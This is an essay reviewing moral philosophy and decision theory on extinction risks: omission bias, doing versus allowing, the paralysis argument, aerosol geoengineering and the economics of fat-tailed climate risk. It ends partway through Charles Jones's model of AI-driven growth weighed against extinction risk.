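This weakens an argument that Ritov and Baron use to show that omissions deserve no special treatment. They imagine a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if the decision-maker does nothing, so everyone would prefer that the decision-maker act. If two risks of extinction are immediate, the argument applies fully, because everyone shares the same danger. But when one risk is immediate and the other is spread over many years, people now alive may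 sensibly prefer the option with the higher eventual risk, while people concerned with later generations prefer the one with the lower eventual risk.

Extinction also differs from the vaccine story in which the only possible victims would have died anyway. The same eight billion people are at risk whether or not humanity takes the step, but the step could kill people whom the background risk would never have killed. Ritov and Baron tested a similar case in which the same children were vulnerable to both the flu and the vaccine, but a child killed by the vaccine might never have caught the flu. The students were no more willing to vaccinate than when different children were vulnerable to each.

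The remaining premise is that causing harm is no worse than allowing it. This is a moral claim, and an experiment on people's preferences cannot settle it. Spranca and colleagues call a way of thinking a bias if it prevents people from achieving their goals, including altruistic ones. Someone whose goals include not killing anyone could refuse to act without undermining those goals. The charge of bias is strongest against a person who says they care only about humanity's survival, accepts that refusing is more dangerous than acting, expects to learn nothing by waiting, and still refuses.

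### Experiments on extinction choices

Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, studied how people gamble when one bad result ends the game. Their 157 participants made 100 choices between two lotteries. The safe lottery gave an even chance of winning a penny. The risky one gave a 47.5% chance of winning 10 pence, a 47.5% chance of winning nothing, and a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the participant could earn nothing more. After extinction, participants kept their earlier winnings in the Keep condition but lost them in the Lose condition.

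In the Keep condition, a player who wants the highest expected winnings should play safe for the first 56 choices and take the risky lottery every time afterwards. A risky choice earns 4.25 pence more than a safe one on average, but has a 5% chance of ending all future earnings, so it is worth taking only when those earnings are expected to be less than 4.25 / 0.05, or 85 pence. This is the case only after the 56th choice. Only about 10% of players who follow this strategy will survive to the end. In the Lose condition, the best strategy also depends on how much the player has already won, and usually involves more caution as that amount grows.

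The participants did not work out these strategies, but their choices changed in the right direction, with more risks towards the end in the Keep condition and fewer in the Lose condition. In the Keep condition 23% survived, more than twice the proportion expected from the best strategy, and Maier and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. Yet they estimate that participants chose the risky lottery 47% of the time at the 50th choice, when they should still have been playing safe. Participants seem to have taken risks too early and then too rarely later on. In the Lose condition 57% survived, not significantly different from the 67% expected.

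Reducing several risks at once is a different problem. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 people to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to prevent three independent disasters. Because any one of the disasters would be fatal, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the three separate chances. If s is the present chance of surviving a disaster, v is the money spent on preventing it, and a is the improvement that each unit of money brings, the participants had to maximise

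(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Reducing the worst danger is especially valuable because the chances of surviving each disaster are multiplied together. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another, its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% would double this to 3.2%, but raising the 4% to only 9% would increase it to 3.6%. The best way to divide the money depends on the ratio s/a for each disaster, and disasters with a lower ratio should receive more.

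Participants rightly gave more money to projects that brought larger improvements, but they did not respond enough to low chances of survival and spread the money too evenly. Describing the projects in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't help, and neither did showing by how much each project could multiply the chance of survival. These results exclude people who failed an attention check, who made up between a third and three-fifths of recruits, depending on the version. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each with its effect on the total risk, so that they do not have to compare projects one at a time. The same advice would help people compare acting with refusing, since the total risk from acting includes any background danger that remains after success.

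Neither experiment measures omission bias. In the gambling game, both lotteries require an active choice, the safe one carries no risk of extinction, and participants can lose only a small bonus. In the spending task, every option reduces the danger and none can cause a disaster. A direct test would give people two risks of extinction, one from acting and one from not acting, and then swap the two probabilities. Spranca and colleagues did this with the 15% and 20% risks of brain damage, and a similar experiment could measure how many people would accept a higher risk of extinction to avoid causing it themselves.

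## Whether causing deaths is worse than allowing them

Even an experiment of this kind could not show that refusing is a mistake. Many philosophers accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than those against allowing an equal harm. The doctrine can justify refusing a gamble with extinction only if it is true and applies to risks as well as to certain deaths.

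### Why the difference might matter

The philosopher Philippa Foot supported the doctrine with pairs of cases. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) repeats her example of a driver hurrying to a beach to save five people from the tide. The only path is narrow, and the driver can get there in time only by running over someone walking along it. Most people think this would be wrong. Yet if one person were drowning at another beach, the driver could leave that person to die and save the five. One person dies and five live in both cases. Foot explained the difference by saying that a right not to be harmed is usually harder to override than a right to be helped.

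Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that people's lives belong to them only if they have this stronger right. If the driver could kill the walker whenever that saved more people, the walker's life would in effect be a resource for everyone to use. Fiona Woollard added in 2015 that people also need protection from unlimited demands for help. If allowing harm were as bad as doing it, everyone would have to give up their time, belongings and even parts of their bodies whenever others needed them more.

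The doctrine doesn't fully explain the beach case, because a driver who kills the walker also saves five people by acting. MacAskill and Mogensen therefore follow the philosopher Shelly Kagan and add a second principle, that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them by the same amount.

Quinn's argument applies better to some extinction gambles than to others. If refusing the gamble is safe and success would only make people richer, taking it endangers everyone for a benefit that some of them may not want, and they can object much as the walker can. But if taking the gamble would remove a greater danger to the same people, it does not sacrifice some of them for others the way the driver would.

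### A threshold for risk

Someone who takes a 1% risk of extinction will probably harm nobody, so a rule against killing does not settle whether they may take it. This is a particular problem for people who think some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) describes a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, perhaps on purpose. A rescuer can save them only by shooting the skier. If an absolute rule forbids killing innocent people but not deliberate attackers, its defenders must also say how sure the rescuer has to be that the skier is guilty.

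Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply a rule against killing innocent people when the outcome is uncertain. A rule against any chance of killing an innocent person would forbid almost everything, because hardly any probability is exactly zero. A rule that applies only when the rescuer is certain the victim is innocent would almost never apply. The third option is a threshold. Suppose a rescuer may shoot a skier if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%, and there are two skiers on different slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shot on its own but forbids firing both, because the chance that at least one of them kills an innocent person is 7.8%.

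Risks of extinction add up in the same way. With a threshold of 1%, two independent steps that each carry a 0.6% risk are acceptable separately, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2%. Judging each step only when it comes up would be worse, because the risks humanity had already survived would no longer count. A world that kept taking steps that each carried a 0.9% risk would never break the rule, but over 77 of them extinction would be more likely than survival.

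Huemer points out that applying the threshold to a whole series of acts would forbid criminal justice in any large society, because even courts that convict only on overwhelming evidence will almost certainly punish an innocent person over millions of trials. He also considers a threshold for the risk to each individual. Courts could meet that one because they are unlikely to convict any particular innocent person. But an individual threshold doesn't help with extinction, because each gamble threatens the same people.

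The individual threshold can also have absurd implications. Huemer imagines a soldier who could end a war in either of two ways, each of which would save many more people than it killed. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or destroy a city chosen at random from ten, each with a million innocent people. If the threshold is 10%, he may not shoot the man but may destroy the city.

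Huemer prefers to give up absolute prohibitions. If the certainty of killing someone counts against an act with weight W, a probability p of killing them counts with weight p × W, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, also treats risk as a matter of degree, arguing that killing an innocent person is worse if the act was riskier, because a riskier killing shows the victim more disrespect and does more to undermine their security.

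On this approach, a person can count an extinction they cause as k times as bad as one they allow, much as the students in the vaccine experiments gave extra weight to deaths caused by the vaccine. If an action would remove a background extinction risk of q and bring no other benefit, they should take it only if its own risk of causing extinction is below q / k.

### A drive across town

Weighting harms by their probability avoids the trouble with thresholds, but MacAskill and Mogensen (2021) found that it leads to a different problem. In their example, someone drives to the supermarket, slightly delaying some people in traffic and speeding others up. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. Each trip therefore has a significant chance of changing who is born. The new person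 will affect other people's movements and probably have children, so the number of people who owe their existence to the trip keeps growing.

Some of the people who exist because of a car trip will kill others. American motorists have three or four accidents in a lifetime on average, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred is involved in a fatal crash. But the trip also prevents other people from existing, and some of them would have had fatal crashes too, so the driver has no reason to expect more deaths from making the trip than from staying at home.

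Someone who simply counts lives can ignore these effects because they cancel out in expectation, but they do not cancel out if causing a death counts for more than preventing one. Suppose a trip to buy a pint of milk will eventually cause a hundred deaths and prevent a hundred. If each death caused counts as two and each death prevented counts as one, the trip scores −100, which outweighs the benefit of the milk.

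MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A total below the average saves a life, a total at or above the average kills someone, and the person who rolls the dice gets a dollar. They think that standard views which give extra weight to doing harm clearly forbid rolling the dice, and that these views should forbid the drive for the same reason. Their argument has four premises:

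1. Almost anything people do will cause many unforeseeable harms over time, but they have no reason to expect these to outnumber the harms it prevents.
2. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it, and stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit.
3. The reasons for benefiting people oneself are no stronger than the reasons for allowing them to benefit.
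4. The unforeseeable effects of an action matter more in total than the foreseeable ones.

It follows that people should do as little as possible, so that they merely allow whatever happens. Without the third premise, extra credit for saving lives could cancel the extra blame for causing deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen defend this premise with a case in which someone has the only vial of a drug and can either use it to save one patient or let another person use it to save five. The first person should clearly let the other have it, even though this means saving nobody themselves.

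MacAskill and Mogensen think it is absurd to conclude that people should sit still. They think anyone who accepts the usual principles about harm must therefore change those principles or find another way to avoid the conclusion.

### Ways out of paralysis

The philosopher James Lenman suggested in 2000 that people need not consider effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. But it is hard to say which effects these are. If they are the effects with a probability below some fixed level, a person could ignore a small enough chance that pressing a button would kill someone, and also the same chance that it would kill a million people, which MacAskill and Mogensen find absurd. A fixed cut-off would be even harder to defend for extinction.

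The driver may still be responsible even though other people's choices come between the trip and the deaths. An arms dealer, for example, should refuse to supply a murderous dictator even if a competitor will make the sale. Similarly, the physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb could not have excused igniting the atmosphere by saying that Germany would have run the same test.

People can also do harm, rather than merely allow it, by staying still. If an earthquake throws someone on top of a stranger, and the person lies there until the stranger suffocates, the person seems to have killed the stranger. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what makes this case different, but they consider it unusual. Obstruction is a more likely exception in decisions about extinction. A government that declines to take a protective step allows a danger to continue, but if it stops others from taking that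 step, it is more like someone who holds back a lifeguard.

The forum post *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* objects to the broad idea of causing that the paralysis argument uses. In its example, a mother's marriage to the father caused her child's birth in the sense that matters morally, but her schoolteacher did not. In this narrower sense, people cause an outcome only if they make it more likely than the alternatives.

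Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, other things being equal, if the behaviour did not increase anyone's risk of harm as judged beforehand. For example, the distant effects of driving to the supermarket are as likely to save any particular person as to kill them, so the trip is permissible.

MacAskill and Mogensen had already rejected a similar reply, using a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more patients on board. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance makes everyone safer, but buying it still seems wrong. This may not count against Unruh. Ordinary ambulances also hit pedestrians occasionally because they drive fast, and towns buy them without hesitation.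 People may object to Kamm's ambulance because it will run someone over deliberately, while a trip to the supermarket or a step that risks extinction would kill only by accident.

MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred way out is to act for the sake of the distant future, for example by helping to prevent an engineered pandemic that could cause extinction. The expected benefits of such actions are large enough to compare with the unforeseeable harms. However, this permits only actions with that aim, so people would have to devote their whole lives to later generations. MacAskill and Mogensen are willing to accept such a demanding morality. For anyone who isn't, Unruh's solution seems better, because it keeps the doctrine for most ordinary cases of harm and still permits everyday activities such as shopping.

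It also gives a plausible answer about extinction. If refusing is safe, a step with a 1% risk increases everyone's risk of death, and the doctrine applies in full. If the step would end a background risk of 0.1% a year, it makes a newborn safer but doubles the risk for someone with five years left to live, from 0.5% to 1%. On Unruh's view, the harm to the older person could still have extra weight.

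### The reversal test

A person may believe they are refusing on principle when they simply prefer things as they are. To check for this, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose in *The Reversal Test* that anyone who thinks increasing a quantity would make the world worse be asked whether decreasing it would also make the world worse. Few quantities are likely to be at their best level already, so a person who rejects both changes should explain why this one is. Their example is a safe treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. Many people who oppose it would also oppose making everyone less intelligent, which suggests that they think the present level is best.

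These people might reply that any change would be disruptive. The double reversal test is meant to answer this. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but the treatment would exactly offset the damage, so people use it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before it arrived. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for using the treatment is strong even if the water was never poisoned.

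We can apply the simple test to a person who refuses a 1% risk of extinction in return for a world that is 10% better. The reverse trade would make the world about 10% worse but reduce an existing risk of extinction by one percentage point, perhaps by banning a useful but dangerous technology. A person who would support the ban is consistently cautious and passes the test. A person who rejects both changes prefers exactly the balance of risk and benefit that the world has now. They might have a reason, such as believing that life is already so good that further gains hardly matter but losses still do. Without such a reason, they are probably biased towards the present state.

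Bostrom and Ord accept that the present state is sometimes worth keeping. The United States may be right not to adopt the metric system, because switching could cost more than it is worth, and making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes and buildings for no obvious benefit. They also accept that people can reasonably refuse a change when they have little to gain and much to lose. But they point out that uncertain results may be better than expected as well as worse, and that a risky change can reduce other risks.

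The simple test is also less reliable when a change is irreversible. People who oppose both raising and lowering a tax can try a different rate and change it back, but nobody can undo extinction. Someone who refuses a 1% risk because research may soon reduce it has a reason to keep things as they are for now, even if they don't think the present state is best.

The double reversal test has a different weakness, because Bostrom and Ord assume that the treatment is medically safe. Suppose instead that it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Let today's world be worth 1, a world with only the poison 0.9, one with both the poison and the treatment 1, and one with only the treatment 1.005. Once the water is poisoned, people should use the treatment, because 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.9. When the poison disappears, they should not add more, because 1.005 is more than 1. But if there had never been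 any poison, the treatment would be worth 0.99 × 1.005, or about 0.995, and they should refuse it. By the time the poison disappears, people have already survived the 1% risk, so their wish to stay more intelligent doesn't show that the risk would be worth taking today.

Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge that the two situations may differ morally even if their consequences are the same. Giving people the treatment is an act, whereas letting the poison disappear is not. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing could therefore object to the treatment but not to letting the poison disappear, without being biased towards the status quo.

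### When a refusal is still justified

The case for refusing on principle is strongest when refusing is safe. Suppose it is, and that a step has a 1% risk of extinction but would make the world 2% better if it succeeded. If extinction counts as 0 and today's world as 1, the break-even risk is just under 2%, so someone who maximises expected value accepts. A person who gives extra weight to causing extinction might count it as −1 if their own act causes it. Their break-even risk is 0.02 / 2.02, or 0.99%, so they refuse. They still weigh the benefits, and would accept the same step if success made the world 3% better.

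The same person has a much weaker case if refusing carries a 5% risk of extinction that the step would remove. To justify refusing, they would have to count causing extinction as at least five times as bad as allowing it. If both dangers are immediate and we would learn nothing by waiting, they would also have to explain this to people who would face a fifth of the risk if someone took the step.

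## Cooling the planet with aerosols

Comparing two risks is simple when the size of each is known, but in climate engineering neither is known. Governments could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and either spraying or not spraying could end in disaster. Few researchers expect either choice to cause human extinction. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) reviewed the worst effects the particles might have, looking for disasters that could kill 10 to 25% of the world's population. The case is still relevant here because governments have no safe option.

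### How the cooling works and why stopping is dangerous

In stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or a similar substance into the stratosphere, where it would form a thin haze that reflects a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions do the same. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet by about half a degree.

The haze would not remove greenhouse gases, and carbon dioxide would keep acidifying the oceans. Because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and half the particles are gone after about eight months, the flights would have to continue until people had removed enough carbon dioxide to manage without them. Dimmer sunlight also does not cancel greenhouse warming evenly. Tang and Kemp cite studies in which monsoon regions get less rain, and in which injection along the equator cools the tropics too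 much and the poles too little.

Suppose the haze is offsetting 2°C of warming when the flights stop. Two years later, only an eighth of the particles remain. The offset warming occurs within years, whereas at the present rate of roughly 0.25°C a decade it would take about eighty. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock. One threshold that Tang and Kemp cite is warming of 0.3°C a decade. A sudden stop would reach it only if the haze had been offsetting about 0.6°C or more, so a thinner haze could end abruptly without much harm.

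### Weitzman's argument about extreme warming

In late 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that current policies would warm the planet by about 2.8°C by 2100. The climate could be more sensitive than such projections assume. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 3°C, with at most a 10% chance that the true figure lies outside the range of 2 to 5°C. The IPCC describes outcomes with a probability below 5% as "extremely unlikely". Quiggin (2018) points out in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that this phrase would also describe most of the dangers people insure against, such as car crashes.

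In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman thought that such outcomes might matter more than all the likely ones together. He used a standard formula in which a doubling of carbon dioxide causes 1.2 / (1 − g) degrees of warming, where g measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. If thawing soils release extra greenhouse gases, g goes up. An increase of 0.067, which he took from an earlier study, would raise warming of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but warming of 10°C to 22.6°C. Combining this effect with 22 published studies, he guessed that a doubling had a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of causing more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", and they look much too high compared with the IPCC's later range, although it leaves out the gases from thawing soils.

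Weitzman's main argument doesn't depend on those numbers. When calculating an expected loss, an analyst can usually ignore the most extreme cases, because their probabilities shrink much faster than the losses grow. Weitzman argued that this fails when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. People learn how often things happen from experience, and they have seen very few planetary catastrophes. They are therefore unsure how widely the outcomes are spread, and averaging over the possible spreads gives the extremes more weight.

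In Weitzman's model, this uncertainty produces a fat tail of futures in which consumption is close to zero. With a standard risk-averse utility function, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and it rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of one more guaranteed unit in the future is then infinite, so people today should give up almost anything to provide it. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

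He made the answer finite by limiting how bad the end of civilisation, or of life on Earth, could be, but the answer then depended on the limit, which no market or experiment can reveal. In one of his examples, the end of all life has a probability of 0.5% and is 1,000 units of utility worse than today. Consuming an amount C has a utility of −1/C, and today's consumption counts as 1, so today's utility is −1. The risk lowers expected utility by 5, to −6, which is also the utility of living safely on a sixth of today's consumption. People should therefore be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If the end of all life were only 100 units worse than today, they should be willing to give up 33%.

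Estimates of the damage are hardly better. Many economic models multiplied consumption by 1 / (1 + aT²), where T is the warming and a is a constant fitted to the losses expected at 2 or 3°C. If 3°C costs 3% of consumption, this formula gives a loss of only 26% at 10°C, a temperature that Weitzman thought would bring mass extinctions. He preferred an exponential formula, which gives the same loss at 3°C but 74% at 20°C, compared with 58% under the usual formula. He admitted he could not prove that his formula was better.

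### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that no society behaves as the theorem requires. Suppose an asteroid might strike the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay to deflect it whether the chance of an impact is one in 10 billion or one in 10^1,000,000. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

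He also showed that a fat tail alone does not produce an infinite result. In his simplified version, k describes how quickly extreme losses become rare and α measures aversion to risk. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if α is at least k + 1. He estimated k at about 3 from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, including those caused by wars and revolutions. An infinite result would therefore require an α of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide could hardly cause more than about 12°C of warming.

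The asteroid example is convincing, but the historical evidence is weaker. A ruined country can import food and borrow money from intact ones, and a collapse of the whole world could not appear in his data. The limit on temperature doesn't remove the problem either, since Weitzman had already replied that even with limited warming, the damage would be almost unlimited for practical purposes. *Testing the dismal theorem* later applied a statistical test to the estimated costs of carbon emissions from three widely used economic models. The estimates from two of the models did not support the theorem, while those from the third did if it gave enough weight to the distant future.

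Nordhaus also made a point that matters more for aerosols. The theorem implies that the expected loss is enormous, but it doesn't compare policies. Weitzman thought aerosols might be a cheap way to make extreme heat less likely in an emergency, but that people needed to understand the side effects much better. He asked how the worst outcomes of warming compared with the worst outcomes of geoengineering, and said he did not know. If both expected losses were infinite, comparing them would not show which option was better. If both are finite, his argument is a good reason to include the extreme outcomes of both warming and geoengineering in the comparison.

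### What could go wrong with the aerosols

Tang and Kemp found that the particles themselves do not seem capable of causing a global catastrophe, although they can't rule out an unforeseen tipping point. They found several smaller dangers, such as poorer harvests in some regions, changes in where diseases spread, and quarrels between countries over who controls the temperature. Their greatest concern is termination shock, the rapid heating that would follow if the flights stopped for long. A large haze would make the probable outcomes milder but the improbable ones much worse, because this heating would add to the harm from any disaster severe enough to stop the flights.

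*Double catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a scenario in which a nuclear war or a pandemic destroys society's ability to continue the aerosol injections, and the survivors then face a sudden rise in temperature. After a nuclear war, smoke would cool the world before this warming began.

Such disasters may not be remote. Tang and Kemp cite one model that puts the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. If that figure is right and stays constant, the risk over a century is about 60%. For a solar storm large enough to wreck power grids and satellites, they cite estimates of 0.46% to 20.3% per decade, equivalent to about 5% to 90% over a century. That range is too wide to help much in planning a century of flights.

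Critics of this worry reply that the first few months without injections would do little harm, which leaves time to restart them. They add that the flights would be cheap enough for the leading economies to afford even after losing three-quarters of their income. Tang and Kemp doubt that governments would be so sensible in a crisis. They point to the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments failed to provide another 3 billion doses of vaccine that would have brought benefits worth $17.4 trillion for at most $120 billion. This is a fair warning about cooperation, but a country that feared sudden heating could resume the flights on its own.

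### Comparing the two risks

Baum and colleagues suggest that if the aim is to minimise the risk of global catastrophe, and no better form of geoengineering exists, society should use aerosols only if a catastrophe from climate change alone is more likely than the double catastrophe. But the double catastrophe might be more likely to end in extinction, because it would strike people who had already lived through a collapse.

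Let w be the chance that warming alone causes extinction, q the chance that some other disaster stops the injections for years, and t the chance that the sudden heating then kills off survivors who would otherwise have recovered. If aerosols remove w completely, they are safer whenever q × t is less than w. The other disaster does not count against them, because it would have happened anyway. The forum post *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk* puts the existential risk from climate change at arguably around 1%. If w is 1% and q is 20%, aerosols are safer as long as t is below 5%. If w is only 0.01%, t must be below 0.05%. Aerosols could also change q, by preventing wars that extreme heat would have caused or by starting wars over their use.

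Researchers can better estimate ordinary harm. In *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024) combined two climate models with statistics on how heat and cold affect death rates. In their main example, the world has warmed by 2.5°C in 2080 and geoengineering cools it by 1°C. They estimate that this would prevent over 400,000 deaths a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 million fewer deaths to 1.2 million more. Deaths would fall in hotter, poorer regions and rise in cooler, richer ones. In an earlier version of the study, they found that the benefit considerably outweighed the direct deaths from sulphate particles.

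*Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality* assumes an idealised form of cooling and describes its analysis as a useful first step, not a complete comparison of the risks. Its main estimate covers temperature deaths while the cooling is working, so it leaves out the chance of a double catastrophe, which could easily change the answer. Saving 400,000 lives a year for fifty years would save 20 million people, the expected death toll of a 0.2% risk of extinction in a world of 10 billion. Counting later generations would make the break-even risk far smaller, but it would also add weight to any risk of extinction from warming itself.

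| | Without aerosols | With a large haze |
|---|---|---|
| Expected course | About 2.8°C of warming by 2100 on current policies | Over 400,000 fewer deaths a year for 1°C of cooling, in Harding and colleagues' example |
| What would make it a catastrophe | A climate more sensitive than expected | A disaster that stops the flights for years |
| Estimated odds of that | At most 10% that sensitivity lies outside 2 to 5°C | 0.9% a year for accidental nuclear war; 0.46% to 20.3% a decade for a severe solar storm |
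| Speed of the warming | Decades to centuries | Years |

### The precautionary principle

Many people respond to dangers like these with the precautionary principle. In its strong form, it forbids any action that might cause serious harm until someone shows that the action is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that this principle is useless rather than too cautious, because every option carries risks. It forbids injecting aerosols because of termination shock, but it also forbids leaving the planet to warm. Very rapid cuts in emissions could violate it too if they kept poor countries poor. Weitzman had a similar worry when he asked whether his own argument, taken literally, would "freeze all progress".

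Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to give advice only because people overlook some risks. They notice the dangers of a new technology more than those of doing without it, partly because they expect to regret losses more than missed gains and partly because they believe nature is benign. This resembles the omission bias in the vaccination experiments, but in this case it could mislead people in either direction. For example, someone who thinks only about heatwaves may overlook what happens when the aerosol flights stop.

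Several narrower principles avoid the contradiction. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. That permits both aerosol research and emissions cuts, but it does not rank them. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, which rejects any precaution that the same version of the principle would both recommend and forbid. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify aerosols, they fail this test, because the possibility of a termination shock would also rule them out.

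Sunstein's own proposal applies to catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate. He would consider choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin, while still taking its costs into account. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, would use maximin only if people also care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum and find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. He would consider only realistic outcomes, so that a far-fetched one could not determine the choice.

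Maximin counts heavily against a thick haze, whose worst outcome is a nuclear war followed by several degrees of sudden warming. It counts less against a haze thin enough to stop safely, especially alongside deep cuts in emissions. But maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is, and Gardiner's second condition is hard to meet because the haze could save hundreds of thousands of lives a year, a gain that people in the hottest countries have good reason to care about. Tang and Kemp themselves question whether maximin is a sensible way to make this choice.

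### Who causes the harm

The objection that injecting aerosols would do harm, while leaving the planet to warm would only allow it, is less persuasive than it was for asteroids, because people caused the warming too. A country that has emitted large amounts of carbon dioxide and then refuses to cool the planet is more like a poisoner who withholds the antidote than a bystander. The doctrine of doing and allowing still applies to harm from the haze itself. People who died of cold because of the haze, mostly in cooler and richer regions, would have a complaint like that of the walker on Foot's narrow path, although those regions have also produced a large share of the emissions.

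The psychologists Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin reported in 2014 that people judged the same harm, such as the deaths of birds, more severely when humans caused it than when nature did. This may help explain why a drought caused by aerosols would anger people more than one they blamed on the weather. The finding doesn't show that people would judge aerosols more harshly than warming if they remembered that humans had caused both.

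### Research, companies and bans

The option to wait is unusually attractive at first. A small trial could stop within a year or two, and its effects would fade as the particles fell out of the air. Stopping would become more dangerous as the haze thickened and greenhouse gases built up, so an initially reversible policy could become almost impossible to end. Research is therefore worth more before a large programme begins than after, and Weitzman called for much more of it. The main objection is that even the prospect of a technical remedy might weaken efforts to cut emissions, which would leave more warming for the aerosols to offset.

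In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded details of its launches. Another company, Stardust, is developing its own reflective particle and raised $60 million later that year.

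Some American states have banned the release of substances meant to alter the weather or the sunlight. Tennessee did so in 2024, and Florida made it a felony in 2025. State laws cannot stop another country from injecting particles into the shared stratosphere. Tang and Kemp warn that a government impatient for cooling might act too fast on its own, and the danger is greater if nobody has studied the consequences. A ban on large-scale use leaves people free to choose it later, but if the ban also covers small experiments, they lose much of what they could learn while they wait and the planet keeps warming.

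## An economist's model of growth against extinction

Unlike aerosols, which could at best spare people some of the harm from warming, advanced AI might make people many times richer, but many researchers fear that it could also kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used a simple model to calculate how much risk of extinction such growth would justify. His answers range from zero to more than 90%, depending mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer and on whether AI would also help people live longer.

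### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines a planner who wants to maximise total welfare and can run an advanced AI for T years. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is an annual risk δ that everyone dies. Consumption therefore rises from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount every year forever. If u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, and extinction counts as zero, the planner maximises

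e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI a little longer has a cost and a benefit. Per extra year, the danger costs δ × u(c), while growth adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner should continue while the benefit is greater and stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the utility of the year into an amount of consumption, and dividing that amount by c, what a person consumes in a year, converts it into years of consumption.

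Jones puts this value at about 6 for the United States today. He starts from a standard figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old, who might live for another 40 years. Each of those years is then worth $250,000, about six times the average annual consumption of $40,000. A year of life can be worth more than a person spends in it because the first few thousand dollars, which pay for food and shelter, matter far more than the last few thousand.

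Suppose the AI brings 10% growth with a 1% annual risk of extinction. At first, each extra year of running it means an expected loss of 1% of a year of life, which is worth 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the planner switches the AI on. At an annual risk of 2%, the loss is worth 12% and the planner leaves it off. The loss and the gain are equal at a risk of about 1.7% a year.

### How quickly consumption loses its value

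As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life becomes worth more dollars. The planner therefore stops at some point, and how soon depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, γ. Jones uses a standard utility function,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ is 1

He counts today's consumption as 1 and chooses the constant ū so that a year of life is worth 6 today. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before when γ is 2, and a quarter as much when γ is 3. The table gives his results for 10% growth and an annual risk of 1%.

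| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
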